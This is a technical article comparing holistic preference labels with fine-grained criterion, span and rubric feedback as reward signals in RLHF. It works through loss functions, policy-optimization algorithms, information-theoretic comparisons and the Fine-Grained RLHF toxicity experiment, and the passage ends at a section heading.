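# Fine-Grained Criterion Feedback and Holistic Preference Labels as Training Signals for Language Models

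## How judgments become a training signal

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) is a method for training a language model on people's judgments of its answers. Pretraining teaches a model to continue text, but the most likely continuation of a question is often not a helpful reply, so developers train the model further. Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, breaks the basic recipe into three steps. Developers fine-tune the model, called the policy, until it can follow a user's request. They collect judgments of its answers and train a second model, the reward model, to predict those judgments. Then they adjust the policy so that the reward model scores its answers highly. In newer variants, another language model, called the judge, makes some or all of the judgments.

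The judgments come in two broad kinds. A holistic preference label records which of two responses someone found better overall, and sometimes how much better. Fine-grained feedback divides the judgment by criterion (such as accuracy or completeness), by location in the response, or by both. Most RLHF has used holistic labels. In *Fine-Grained Human Feedback Gives Better Rewards for Language Model Training*, Wu, Hu and colleagues (2023) objected that such a label conveys little about a long answer because it doesn't show which part of the text has which problem. That objection seems clearly right, but finer labels may still not train a better model for the same money. They may cost more to collect, and much of their detail can be lost before it reaches the policy. Lambert still lists the comparison of pairwise preferences with multi-axis feedback among the field's open questions.

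### One answer, four labels

Suppose someone asks what causes the seasons, and the policy gives answer A: "Earth's axis tilts by about 23 degrees. In June the planet is also at its closest to the Sun, which makes the northern summer hot. In December the northern half leans away from the Sun and gets less light." The second sentence is wrong (Earth is closest to the Sun in early January), and the answer omits that the seasons are reversed in the southern hemisphere. Answer B, sampled from the same policy, gets the distance right and covers both hemispheres, but is three times as long.

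An annotator who compares the two picks B. To learn from that choice, most reward models rely on the Bradley-Terry model, which gives each response a score $r$ and treats the chance of preferring B as a logistic function of the difference between the scores. The loss is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the annotator's actual choice:

$$P(B \succ A) = \sigma(r_B - r_A), \qquad \mathcal{L}_{\text{BT}} = -\log \sigma(r_B - r_A), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

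If the reward model initially scores A at 0.9 and B at 0.4, it gives B a 38% chance of winning, and the loss is 0.97. Training pushes B's score up and A's down, and by the time B leads by 2 points the loss has fallen to 0.13. The annotator's label determines only the direction of that push. It doesn't single out the second sentence, and the reward model needs many other pairs to learn whether B won for its accuracy, its coverage or its length. The label also doesn't show how good either answer is in absolute terms, since adding the same constant to both scores leaves the loss unchanged. *Attention-Limited Reward Learning* (2026) derives that, under the Bradley-Terry model, a label is most informative when the two responses are close to evenly matched.

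Some annotators also record how strong their preference is. *HelpSteer2-Preference* (Wang, Bukharin and colleagues, 2024) had them choose between "slightly better", "better" and "much better", and coded the strength as $m = 1, 2, 3$. The loss can use $m$ in two ways. Subtracting it as a margin, $-\log \sigma(r_B - r_A - m)$, pushes the scores further apart when the preference is strong. Using it as a multiplier, $-m \log \sigma(r_B - r_A)$, is equivalent to including the pair $m$ times in the data. Lambert describes early work that collected preferences on an eight-point scale but reduced them to a binary label for training.

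Now rate answer A alone. Wang and colleagues used five attributes, each on a five-point scale: helpfulness, correctness, coherence, complexity and verbosity. Say that A gets 2, 1, 4, 1 and 1 on a scale from 0 to 4. The reward model outputs five numbers $\hat a_k$ instead of one, and training minimizes their average squared distance from the annotator's ratings $a_k$:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{reg}} = \frac{1}{5}\sum_{k=1}^{5} (\hat a_k - a_k)^2$$

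If the model had predicted 2.5, 3, 4, 1 and 1.5, the squared errors would be 0.25, 4, 0, 0 and 0.25. Correctness accounts for nearly all of the loss, so the update mostly changes the model's estimate of correctness. The rating is more specific than the preference label and doesn't require a second answer. But it still doesn't show where the mistake is, and no attribute specifically covers the omission, which can only lower the helpfulness or correctness rating. To train a policy, the developer also has to choose one of the five numbers or combine them into a single weighted score.

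A third annotator marks the faulty text. In the scheme of Wu and colleagues, annotators highlight spans that are irrelevant, repetitive or incoherent, and spans that are factually wrong or unverifiable. Each kind of error has its own reward model. For answer A, the factuality model learns "error" for the second sentence and "no error" for the other two. When it later scores the policy's output, it gives $+1$ to each sentence in which it detects no error and $-1$ to each of the others. Wu and colleagues weight factuality by 0.5, so answer A receives $+0.5$, $-0.5$ and $+0.5$ at the ends of its three sentences. Annotators can't highlight the omission, because missing text has no location. They can only flag the whole response as incomplete, so the completeness model still learns from pairwise comparisons with the same Bradley-Terry loss as before, but the comparisons are about that single criterion.

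The last format is a checklist. Gunjal, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Rubrics as Rewards*, gave each prompt its own rubric of 7 to 20 items and had a judge decide for each item whether the response meets it. With $c_j = 1$ for a yes, $c_j = 0$ for a no, and $w_j$ as the weight of item $j$, the reward is the normalized weighted sum of the verdicts:

$$r = \frac{\sum_j w_j c_j}{\sum_j w_j}$$

A rubric for the seasons question might have four criteria: the response names the tilt of the axis (essential, weight 1.0), avoids explaining summer by distance from the Sun (pitfall, 0.9), mentions the opposite seasons in the south (important, 0.7) and stays short (optional, 0.3). Gunjal and colleagues assigned these weights to their four categories. Answer A meets only the first and last criteria and scores $1.3/2.9 = 0.45$. Answer B fails only on length and scores $2.6/2.9 = 0.90$. Dividing by the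 total weight makes scores comparable between prompts with longer and shorter rubrics. This method doesn't need a reward model trained on human labels; any human contribution went into the rubric and the reference answer behind it. There are other ways to combine verdicts, such as giving the judge the whole rubric and asking for one rating.

Verdicts on individual criteria can be converted into a preference for B, the answer with the higher total, but the preference can't be converted back into verdicts. Xie, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Small Language Models as Judges for Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, judge one response against one item at a time because a pairwise comparison collapses all the criteria into a single outcome. The weighted sum also collapses them, since the policy gets 0.45 for answer A but not which criteria the answer passed or failed. Motwani, Krishnan and colleagues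 (2026), in *Rubric Curriculum RL*, treat this as a credit assignment problem in which the criteria dilute one another.

### From reward to policy

How much of a label's detail reaches the policy depends on the algorithm that does the last step. Three are common.

Proximal policy optimization (PPO) assigns credit token by token. The policy writes a response and collects rewards. Alongside it a value model, typically about as large as the policy, predicts at each token how much reward is still to come. The advantage $A_t$ measures how much better things turned out after token $t$ than the value model had predicted. PPO raises the probability of tokens with positive advantage and lowers the others by maximizing

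$$\min\big(\rho_t A_t,\ \text{clip}(\rho_t, 1-\varepsilon, 1+\varepsilon)\,A_t\big)$$

averaged over tokens, where $\rho_t$ is the token's probability under the current policy divided by its probability under the policy that wrote the response. The clipping removes the incentive to push a token's probability further once it has already moved by a fraction $\varepsilon$ in the right direction. In the holistic case the whole reward arrives at the final token, which makes it hard to train a value model that is accurate everywhere else, as Shao, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *DeepSeekMath*, point out. Wu and colleagues left PPO itself alone and changed only the reward that goes into it:

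$$r_t = \sum_{k}\sum_{j} \mathbb{1}(t = T_j^k)\, w_k R_k(x, y, j) \;-\; \beta \log \frac{\pi_\theta(a_t \mid s_t)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(a_t \mid s_t)}$$

Here $R_k(x,y,j)$ is the score that reward model $k$ gives to segment $j$ of response $y$ to prompt $x$, $w_k$ is that model's weight, and $T_j^k$ is the position where the segment ends. The last term, standard in RLHF, penalizes the policy $\pi_\theta$ for drifting away from the reference model $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ that training started from. It compares the probabilities the two models assign to token $a_t$ given the preceding text $s_t$. With one reward model and one segment, the formula reduces to ordinary holistic RLHF.

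Group relative policy optimization (GRPO), which Shao and colleagues introduced, does away with the value model. The policy writes a group of responses to the same prompt, and each response's advantage is its reward relative to the rest of the group:

$$\hat A_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r_1, \dots, r_G)}{\text{std}(r_1, \dots, r_G)}$$

If answers A and B are grouped with two others and the four checklist rewards are 0.45, 0.90, 0.45 and 0.55, the advantages are about $-0.7$, $1.7$, $-0.7$ and $-0.2$. Every token of answer A then gets the same $-0.7$, in both the correct first sentence and the false second one. If all the responses in a group earn the same reward, the model has no difference to learn from, however detailed the rubric is. Shao and colleagues also describe a version with a reward after each reasoning step, in which a token's advantage is the sum of the normalized rewards from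 the end of its own step onward. If each sentence were treated as a step, this version would penalize sentences one and two for the error in sentence two, but not sentence three. Some variants, including the one that Motwani and colleagues train with, skip the division by the standard deviation. Lambert explains that the division introduces a bias by giving extra weight to prompts on which nearly all responses score alike, but these can also be the hard prompts where one rare success is worth learning from.

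Direct preference optimization (DPO) needs neither a separate reward model nor fresh responses during training. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, began from the usual goal, high reward with a penalty of strength $\beta$ on drift from the reference model. The policy that best meets this goal has a known form: it multiplies the reference model's probability for each response by $\exp(r/\beta)$ and rescales. Solving for $r$ expresses the reward through the policy's own probabilities, plus a term that depends only on the prompt. That term cancels in the Bradley-Terry difference, which leaves a loss that applies to the policy directly:

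$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}} = -\log \sigma\!\left(\beta \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y_B \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_B \mid x)} - \beta \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y_A \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_A \mid x)}\right)$$

Each DPO step makes B more likely and A less likely, and the step is larger when the policy's implicit reward ranks A above B. DPO can also use ratings and checklists if they are first converted into pairs. *A Survey on Rubric-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Language Models* (Shan and Shao, 2026) lists this as one of three options for criterion scores, along with a single reward and a vector of rewards. With pairs, the criteria influence which pairs exist and which response is preferred in each, but the policy gets no separate signal for each criterion.

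### Three meanings of "fine-grained"

A label can be finer than a plain preference by covering more locations, covering more criteria, or using a finer scale. The four labels on answer A differ in all three ways, and no label is the finest in all three.

| Label | Locations | Criteria | Scale |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overall preference | whole response | one | two outcomes, or six with strength |
| Attribute ratings | whole response | five | five points |
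| Marked errors | clause, sentence or whole response | three | mostly error or no error |
| Checklist verdicts | whole response | one per item | yes or no |

A holistic preference label can distinguish between responses that receive the same score on a rating scale. Wang and colleagues had annotators rate both responses before stating a preference. When both responses had the same helpfulness rating on a five-point scale, the annotators still showed a consistent preference in 45.5% of cases.

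Experiments often change two of these properties at once, which makes it hard to attribute a gain to either. Wu and colleagues avoided this problem in their experiment on reducing toxic text. Both arms used the same toxicity scorer and differed only in whether it scored the finished text or each sentence as it came. Their question-answering experiment compared three criteria at three levels of location with a single preference score at the end. A win there shows that the combination works, but can't by itself show whether the locations or the criteria were responsible. Wang and colleagues partly separated the factors in their own comparison by also training a rating model on helpfulness alone, which removes the extra criteria and leaves the difference between rating and comparing.

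### Counting efficiency and control

Sample efficiency is the improvement gained per unit of some resource, and which format is more efficient can depend on the resource measured. Labels are the obvious unit, but the work behind each label varies. In the question-answering study by Wu and colleagues, an annotator needed about six minutes per question either to mark errors in one response or to give preferences over all six pairs that four responses can form. The formats therefore took the same time per question, but different amounts of time per response read and per judgment recorded. Published dataset sizes can also understate the annotation work. Wang and colleagues sent each pair to three to five annotators, then dropped pairs with too much disagreement or a tied result, so each remaining training label represents several judgments.

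Efficiency can also be measured in training steps or in calls to the judge or reward model. Sentence-level rewards reduced toxicity in fewer steps, but they required one call per sentence instead of one per response. Rubrics can add calls even faster. With 16 responses per prompt, as in the experiments of Gunjal and colleagues, judging 7 to 20 rubric items separately takes 112 to 320 calls per prompt, while an overall rating takes 16. The time per call also varies. Xie and colleagues trained one policy with a 1.7-billion-parameter judge, using a small classifier to read verdicts from its internal states, and another with an 8-billion-parameter judge that wrote out its verdicts. The larger judge took 10.7 times as long, and the policy trained with it had a lower rubric score, 0.594 against 0.643.

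Controllability is how predictably someone can change a chosen quality of the output. One way to make such a change is to reweight the rewards before training. When Wu and colleagues lowered the weight on relevance from 0.4 to 0.2 and kept the other weights fixed, the answers became almost 50% longer. They also became more complete and more factual, so changing one weight affected several qualities. Each new setting of the weights needs a new training run.

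Users can instead control attributes at the time of use if the policy trains on responses with their attribute ratings written into the prompt. A user can then request, say, high correctness and low verbosity, with no retraining. The test is whether the output matches the requested values, including combinations that were rare in the training data.

The third form is to change a criterion. A developer who decides that answers about the seasons should always mention the southern hemisphere can add a line to the rubric. The reward changes at once, though the policy still has to train on it. Motwani and colleagues add a new criterion every 100 training steps and give it half of the total weight, while the earlier criteria share the rest. Holistic labels can't be adjusted this directly, because an annotator's reasons for picking B are already mixed together in the choice. A developer who wants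 different reasons to count has to write new instructions and collect new comparisons.

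## How much one label reveals about each criterion

A holistic preference for one answer over another is only weak evidence about any single criterion. Motwani and colleagues quantify how weak using Fisher information, which measures how precisely an observation lets us estimate an unknown quantity. If each label provides twice the information, half as many labels give the same precision.

### The criterion dilution theorem

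Take two responses and $K$ criteria, and let $\Delta_k$ be the true difference between the responses on criterion $k$. Suppose the developer wants to learn $\Delta_m$, say the difference in accuracy. A judge who compares the responses on accuracy alone follows the Bradley-Terry model:

$$p_{\text{crit}} = \sigma(\beta \Delta_m)$$

Here $\beta$ is the judge's sensitivity. When $\beta$ is high, the judge nearly always picks the better response even if the gap is small, and when it is close to zero, the choice is a coin flip. A holistic judge instead gives each criterion a weight $\alpha_k$, with weights that sum to one, and reacts to the weighted total:

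$$p_{\text{hol}} = \sigma\big(\beta(\alpha_m \Delta_m + Z_m)\big), \qquad Z_m = \sum_{k \neq m} \alpha_k \Delta_k$$

The term $Z_m$ contains everything except accuracy. For answer B, it includes the credit for covering both hemispheres and the penalty for being three times as long. It can strengthen, cancel or reverse the preference that accuracy alone would produce.

For a two-way choice with probability $p$, the Fisher information about $\Delta_m$ is $(p')^2 / [p(1-p)]$, where $p'$ is the rate at which $p$ changes with $\Delta_m$. The logistic function has slope $p(1-p)$, so $p'_{\text{crit}} = \beta\, p_{\text{crit}}(1-p_{\text{crit}})$. The holistic version has an extra factor of $\alpha_m$, because a change in accuracy moves the total by only that fraction. Substituting both gives

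$$I_{\text{crit}} = \beta^2 p_{\text{crit}}(1-p_{\text{crit}}), \qquad I_{\text{hol}} = \alpha_m^2\, \beta^2 p_{\text{hol}}(1-p_{\text{hol}})$$

When both comparisons are close to even, $p(1-p)$ is about $1/4$ in each, so the ratio $I_{\text{hol}}/I_{\text{crit}}$ is $\alpha_m^2$. With five equally weighted criteria, a holistic label carries 1/25 as much information about accuracy as a direct comparison on accuracy.

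If $\beta = 1$ and two responses differ by 0.2 in accuracy but tie on everything else, a judge of accuracy picks the better response 55% of the time and a holistic judge picks it 51% of the time. The holistic judge's rate is a fifth as far from 50%, and distinguishing it from chance takes 25 times as many labels because the number needed grows with the inverse square of that distance.

The ratio changes when the comparison is uneven. If both probabilities lie between 10% and 90%, Motwani and colleagues' bounds put it between 1/69 and 1/9 for a criterion with a weight of 1/5. The holistic label is most informative relative to a direct comparison of accuracy when the accuracy gap is already obvious, because another direct comparison would then add little.

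The theorem also overstates how much a holistic label reveals, as Motwani and colleagues point out, because it treats $Z_m$ as fixed, while in practice the learner doesn't know it. For a single pair of responses, any number of holistic labels would identify only the sum $\alpha_m\Delta_m + Z_m$. Training on many different pairs helps, but not much if the criteria are strongly correlated, for instance if longer answers are nearly always more complete.

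### The same budget spent on the total

The factor of 25 matters for learning about one criterion. But a policy usually trains on a single combined reward, where the relevant unknown is the weighted total $T = \sum_k \alpha_k \Delta_k$. Motwani and colleagues don't analyze this case. The calculations from here up to the discussion of preference scales are this reference's own unless credited to a named source.

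A holistic label responds to $T$ with the full sensitivity $\beta$, so near an even comparison it carries information $\beta^2/4$ about it. The variance of an efficient estimate is one divided by the total information. For five holistic labels that is

$$\text{Var}_{\text{hol}} = \frac{1}{5 \cdot \beta^2/4} = \frac{4}{5\beta^2}$$

Now spend the five labels on one comparison for each of five equal criteria. Each estimate of $\Delta_k$ has variance $4/\beta^2$ and enters the total with a weight of 1/5:

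$$\text{Var}_{\text{crit}} = 5 \cdot \left(\frac{1}{5}\right)^2 \cdot \frac{4}{\beta^2} = \frac{4}{5\beta^2}$$

The two variances are identical. The weight that dilutes a criterion inside the holistic label also shrinks that criterion's error inside the total. (These are large-sample formulas, so it is safer to think of 500 holistic labels against 100 on each criterion. Both give $4/(500\beta^2)$.)

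With unequal weights, criterion labels give the same variance as an equal number of holistic labels only if the developer distributes them in proportion to the weights. Suppose one criterion has a weight of 0.6 and four have 0.1 each. One label per criterion then gives a variance of $1.6/\beta^2$, twice that of five holistic labels, because four of the five labels go to criteria that each have little effect on the total.

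The tie assumes that the judge is equally sensitive to narrow and overall questions, that the developer knows the weights, that errors on different criteria are independent, and that the comparisons are near even. Equal sensitivity is the most doubtful assumption, and it could fail in either direction. A careful holistic judge might form a separate impression of each of the five criteria and then average them. If the errors in those impressions are independent, they partly cancel, which raises the judge's sensitivity to the total by a factor of about $\sqrt{5}$. One holistic label would then be worth as much as five criterion labels. A hurried judge who mostly notices fluency would be much less sensitive to the total than the formula assumes.

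### Where criterion labels can gain

If narrow questions get more reliable answers, the gain can be large, because information grows with the square of sensitivity. An annotator who is twice as sensitive on narrow questions needs a quarter as many labels. *Attention-Limited Reward Learning* derives the same square law for an evaluator's attention, and it suggests why narrow questions might help. A comparison can be hard because the two responses are nearly equal in value, or because the difference is large but difficult to notice. Either way the votes are near 50–50, and the Bradley-Terry model treats both cases as a small gap in value. For example, a reader who doesn't know when Earth is closest to the Sun may find answers A and B about equally convincing. Asking whether the claim about distance is true could prompt that reader to check it, though the narrower question gains nothing if the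 reader still doesn't check.

Uneven attention can also put responses in the wrong order. In one worked example from the same paper, response P is truly better than Q, and Q is better than R. A majority picks the better response in every pair, but the log-odds are $\varepsilon$ for P over Q, $\varepsilon$ for P over R and $5\varepsilon$ for Q over R, because the flaw in R is obvious only next to Q. No set of scores fits all three log-odds. The Bradley-Terry fit gives P about $2.7\varepsilon$, Q about $3.3\varepsilon$ and R zero, which ranks Q above P. More votes of the same kind would not correct the order. Criterion labels would avoid this only if attention were more even within each criterion.

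Criterion labels can also make better use of an annotator's time, because one reading can serve several verdicts. Suppose an annotator takes four minutes to read a question and two answers, and another half minute to give each verdict. A holistic label then takes 4.5 minutes, and five criterion verdicts take 6.5. Per minute, the criterion verdicts carry about 3.5 times as much information about the total. This advantage approaches a factor of five as reading takes up more of the time, and disappears if the annotator must reread everything for each verdict.

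*When More Objectives Make Identification Easier* (Xue, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) proves a similar limit for a neighboring problem, finding the best of several options from noisy scores on $M$ criteria. Seeing all $M$ scores, instead of choosing one to see at a time, cuts the required number of samples by a factor between 1 and $M$. The size of the reduction depends on how the criteria determine the winner. If the first criterion decides the winner except in a tie, the learner can look at that one alone and gains nothing from the rest. The reduction can reach a factor of $M$ when every criterion could change the answer.

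In Xue and colleagues' model, choosing by a weighted total can be up to $M$ times easier than choosing by the single clearest criterion if the criteria all favor the same option, but differences that favor opposite options cancel. When they built test cases from published ratings of four language models on five criteria, choosing by the weighted total was harder in most pairs. The model also assumes that the noise on each criterion is independent, which is optimistic when all the scores come from one reading.

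Labels on each criterion have the clearest advantage when the weights will change later. A developer might have 100 labels on each of five criteria and decide to raise one weight from 0.2 to 0.6, lowering the other four to 0.1. The developer can still estimate the new total from the old labels, with a variance of $0.016/\beta^2$. That is twice the variance from 500 fresh holistic labels, but it needs no new labels. With 500 old holistic labels, the developer could estimate only the old total for those pairs. *Preference learning along multiple criteria* (2021) also uses comparisons on each criterion, but replaces fixed weights with a target set for the results. In a user study on autonomous driving, its solution did better than the von Neumann winner, a standard solution for overall comparisons.

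### Unknown weights, missing criteria and the halo effect

Developers often have to guess how much weight each criterion should get. Suppose answer A is better than answer B by 1 on accuracy and worse by 0.3 on each of four other criteria. With equal weights, A loses by 0.04. If users give accuracy a weight of 0.4 and the others 0.15 each, A should win by 0.22. More criterion labels would only make a developer who uses equal weights more confident that B is better. With a holistic label, the developer doesn't have to guess the weights because the annotator applies them, although they may not be the weights that users or the developer would want.

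A weighted sum may also be the wrong way to combine criteria. *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (2026), a survey of rubrics, describes work showing that some criteria are prerequisites for others. For example, a response that recommends the wrong drug shouldn't earn credit for giving that drug's dose correctly. A weighted sum gives the credit anyway, and it can turn one mistaken verdict into a larger error in the reward.

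Missing criteria cause a similar bias. Suppose a rubric has five equal criteria but omits a sixth quality that accounts for a tenth of the total, and the two responses differ by 1 on that quality. The estimate is then off by 0.1, no matter how many labels the developer collects. With $\beta = 1$, criterion labels still have the lower mean squared error up to 76 labels, because they have fewer sources of noise. Beyond that, holistic labels are more accurate, assuming the holistic judge notices the sixth quality. But according to the same survey, a list of criteria can lead judges to ignore whatever it leaves out, so an overall verdict given after the checklist may also miss that quality.

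Correlated errors are harder to avoid. A rater who likes an essay overall tends to score its grammar, structure and argument too generously, a pattern known as the halo effect. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) cites evidence of it in human ratings going back to Thorndike in 1920, along with related effects in language-model judges. If the errors in $K$ verdicts all have correlation $\rho$ with one another, the verdicts are worth only

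$$K_{\text{eff}} = \frac{K}{1 + (K-1)\rho}$$

independent ones when the developer averages them.

*LLM Judges as Raters* (Sunkavalli, 2026) provides some values for $\rho$, based on twelve language models that scored 977 Portuguese student essays on five competencies. After a statistical model accounted for essay quality and judge severity, the remaining errors on different competencies had an average correlation of 0.26, ranging from 0.15 to 0.49 across judges. At 0.26, five verdicts carry about as much information as 2.4 independent ones. In the example with four minutes of reading, the advantage per minute falls from 3.5 to 1.7. At a correlation of 1, the criterion verdicts would be worse than a holistic label, because the annotator would spend two extra minutes repeating the same opinion.

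These figures are only illustrative, because Sunkavalli measured graded scores rather than two-way comparisons, and the measured halo depends heavily on the calibration. The same human raters had halo values of 0.00 to 0.26 when calibrated alone and 0.36 to 0.59 when calibrated together with the language models. In the shared calibration, at least one of the two human raters had a halo at least as strong as any model's on each set of essays, so there is little reason to think that only models are susceptible.

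When a judge scores every competency in one call, a single impression of the essay can affect all the verdicts. Asking about each competency in a separate call reduced the median correlation from 0.31 to 0.16 across six cheaper models. By the formula above, five verdicts are then worth about 3.0 independent ones, up from about 2.2. But this takes five calls instead of one, and the judge has to process the essay each time.

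The halo effect weakens the original theorem too. If half of an accuracy verdict reflects the overall impression, and accuracy is one of five equal criteria, the verdict's sensitivity to accuracy is $0.5 + 0.5 \times 0.2 = 0.6$. Near an even comparison, the verdict then carries $0.6^2 = 36\%$ of the information attributed to it in the theorem.

### A finer scale for the overall preference

Developers can also make a holistic label more informative by letting annotators record ties and degrees of preference, though this doesn't separate the criteria. A developer who knew exactly what share of people preferred answer B would have a less noisy measure of overall preference, but still couldn't tell how much accuracy contributed to it.

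Many pipelines throw this information away. Liu, Pan and colleagues (2024), in *Reward Modeling with Ordinal Feedback*, note that the team behind Llama 3 collected four strengths of preference, then merged the top two for training and discarded the rest. They propose turning each label into a number $Z$ between 0 and 1. A plain preference is 0 or 1, a tie is 0.5, and "slightly better" might be 0.75. The loss then becomes

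$$\mathcal{L} = -Z \log \sigma(r_1 - r_2) - (1-Z)\log \sigma(r_2 - r_1)$$

which is the ordinary Bradley-Terry loss when $Z$ is 0 or 1.

The one condition their theory needs is that, for every pair, the average of $Z$ over annotators equals the share of the population that prefers the first response. They call this the wisdom of the crowd, a name that comes from a contest Francis Galton reported in 1907. The 787 guesses of an ox's weight averaged 1,197 pounds, and the true weight was 1,198. Individual labels can be far off, as long as the errors average out and the choice of scale doesn't introduce a bias.

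Suppose 80% of people prefer the first response. With only two options, $Z$ is 1 for 80% of annotators and 0 for the rest, so the variance is 0.16. With ties allowed, 60% could answer 1 and 40% could answer 0.5. The average is still 0.8, but the variance falls to 0.06. On a five-point scale with steps of 0.25, 80% could answer 0.75 and 20% could answer 1, which keeps the same average and lowers the variance to 0.01. A summary of the conference version of *Reward Modeling with Ordinal Feedback* (ICML 2025) explains that an annotator who sees a tie but has to pick a winner adds noise whichever response they choose.

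Liu and colleagues measure the benefit with Rademacher complexity, which is how well a class of models can fit random noise. Lower complexity gives a tighter bound on the gap between a model's training loss and its loss on new data. The proof relies on the loss being linear in $Z$, so all scales that meet the condition have the same expected loss, and the finer scale just averages away some of the noise before the model can fit it. Each such scale has a complexity at most that of binary labels and at least that of the exact population share. The theorem also covers DPO. It doesn't quantify the improvement, and it can rank two intermediate scales only if the labels on one are averages of the labels on the other.

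To test this, Liu and colleagues treated the probabilities from a 27-billion-parameter reward model, the "oracle", as the true population share for each pair. They sampled binary, 3-level and 5-level labels from these probabilities and trained two small reward models five times on each label type. They measured accuracy on held-out pairs from the training dataset and on RewardBench, a separate benchmark for reward models.

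| Feedback | Llama 1B, held-out pairs | Llama 1B, RewardBench | Gemma 2B, held-out pairs | Gemma 2B, RewardBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Binary | 93.3% | 76.7% | 93.7% | 82.4% |
| 3-level | 93.6% | 80.2% | 93.8% | 85.8% |
| 5-level | 93.7% | 81.0% | 93.7% | 85.8% |
| Oracle | 93.8% | 81.9% | 94.0% | 87.0% |

On familiar data, the differences are about as small as the variation between runs. On RewardBench, going from two levels to three adds about 3.5 points for both models, and going from three to five adds less than one. With a different loss function, the hinge loss, going from two levels to three adds only 0.4 points for the Llama model, so the size of that gain depends on the training setup.

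A second experiment held the number of pairs at 32,768 and varied the share of ties. Replacing a quarter to three quarters of the clear preferences with ties raised held-out accuracy for both models in most cases, but had no consistent effect on RewardBench scores. Training failed when every pair was a tie, because a model can then satisfy every label by giving all responses the same score.

These experiments support the theory under favorable conditions. Liu and colleagues sampled the labels from the oracle, which guarantees that they satisfy the wisdom-of-the-crowd condition. The finer labels also convey more of what a much larger model had learned, which a human annotator's "slightly better" may not do. A person who chooses that option probably isn't estimating that 75% of the population would agree. Liu and colleagues suggest defining it this way in the annotation guidelines. *Beyond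 Binary Preferences* (2026) instead trains on human labels with seven levels and learns the thresholds between them together with the rewards, so nobody has to decide in advance what number "slightly better" stands for.

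## Error labels against preferences: the Fine-Grained RLHF experiments

In 2023, Wu and colleagues introduced Fine-Grained RLHF to test whether finer feedback trains better models. Researchers had already trained separate reward models for separate qualities, but had merged the scores into one reward for the whole answer. Wu and colleagues kept the scores separate and applied each one at the relevant point in the text. One experiment, on toxic text, compares only the timing of the reward. The other, on long answers to factual questions, is more relevant to deciding which labels a developer should pay for, but is much harder to interpret.

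### Three reward models for one answer

The factuality rewards for answer A on the seasons are only part of what the policy receives in the question-answering experiment. A relevance model also scores each sub-sentence (Wu and colleagues split sentences at commas and semicolons), and a completeness model scores the whole answer, each with a weight of 0.3. Answer A has three sentences, with a comma in the second. Suppose the relevance model finds no fault and the completeness model gives $-0.5$ because the southern hemisphere is missing. Leaving aside the penalty for drifting from the reference model, the policy receives four rewards:

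| Position | Relevance | Factuality | Completeness | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| End of sentence 1 | +0.3 | +0.5 | | +0.8 |
| Comma in sentence 2 | +0.3 | | | +0.3 |
| End of sentence 2 | +0.3 | −0.5 | | −0.2 |
| End of sentence 3 | +0.3 | +0.5 | −0.15 | +0.65 |

The rewards add up to 1.55. Correcting the second sentence would raise the total by 1. Deleting it would lower the total by 0.1, because its two on-topic clauses add 0.6 and the error subtracts only 0.5. Annotators judged relevance without considering accuracy, so a false statement can still receive the full relevance reward. In this example, a developer who would rather have the policy omit a claim than get it wrong needs a factuality weight above 0.6.

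### Toxic text: one classifier, two schedules

For the first experiment, GPT-2 large continued prompts from the web that tend to draw out toxic text. Perspective API, a classifier trained on millions of human-annotated comments, scored the toxicity of the result from 0 to 1. In the holistic arm, the policy received 1 minus the toxicity of the finished text. In the sentence-level arm, Wu and colleagues queried the classifier after every sentence and rewarded the change in its score $P$:

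$$R(y_j) = P(y_1,\dots,y_{j-1}) - P(y_1,\dots,y_j)$$

Suppose the score is 0.05 after the first sentence, 0.45 after the second and 0.40 after the third. The sentence rewards are $-0.05$, $-0.40$ and $+0.05$, so the second sentence receives nearly all the penalty. The rewards sum to $-0.40$, while the holistic reward for the same text is 0.60. If an empty text scores zero, the two totals differ by 1 for every text, so both arms rank finished texts identically. *RED* (2024) applies the same subtraction to individual tokens, using an ordinary holistic reward model, and notes that spreading a reward out in this way leaves the optimal policy unchanged. It can still affect how quickly and reliably training reaches that policy.

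Wu and colleagues measured toxicity as the worst score among four continuations of each prompt, averaged over prompts and three training runs. It fell from 0.192 to 0.130 with a single holistic reward at the end of the text and to 0.081 with sentence-level rewards, a reduction 1.8 times as large. Perplexity, a rough measure of how unnatural a text looks to another language model, rose from 9.58 to 11.75 with the holistic reward but only to 9.77 with sentence-level rewards. Toxicity also fell much faster during training with sentence-level rewards. The continuations were at most 48 tokens long, or about two or three sentences, so one or two extra rewards per text were apparently enough to make a difference.

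The arms used different training settings, however. Wu and colleagues searched the same grid for each arm and chose settings that gave similar fluency. The penalty $\beta$ on drift from the original model was 0.3 in the holistic arm and 0.1 in the sentence-level arm. They also found that a higher penalty makes text more fluent but more toxic, so the weaker penalty could explain some of the faster fall in toxicity and some of the final gap. It probably doesn't explain all of the difference, since the sentence-level policy was also more fluent, and a weaker penalty would normally make it less fluent.

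A second setting, $\lambda$, was 0.99 in the holistic arm and 0.95 in the sentence-level arm. In PPO's advantage estimate, a reward's direct effect on an earlier token shrinks by a factor of $\lambda$ for every token in between, assuming no other discounting. At a distance of 40 tokens, 67% of the effect remains with $\lambda = 0.99$ and 13% with $\lambda = 0.95$. If the only reward comes at the end, $\lambda$ must be high for that reward to affect the first sentence directly, but a high $\lambda$ also makes the advantage estimates noisier. Rewards that arrive sooner allow a lower $\lambda$.

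Perspective API supplied both the training reward and the evaluation scores, so the results don't establish that people would find the text less toxic. This matters less for the comparison, because both arms optimized the score used to grade them. Rerunning the experiment exactly will soon be impossible, because Perspective API will remain active only until December 31, 2026, according to its *Sunset Announcement and Transition Period*. *Bye Bye Perspective API* (Hartmann, Tonneau and colleagues, 2026) describes the service as the de facto standard for automated toxicity measurement and documents how heavily researchers depend on it.

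The toxicity result is good evidence for giving rewards more often, but not for collecting finer human labels, because the classifier was based on the same human judgments in both arms.

### Long answers: six minutes, spent two ways

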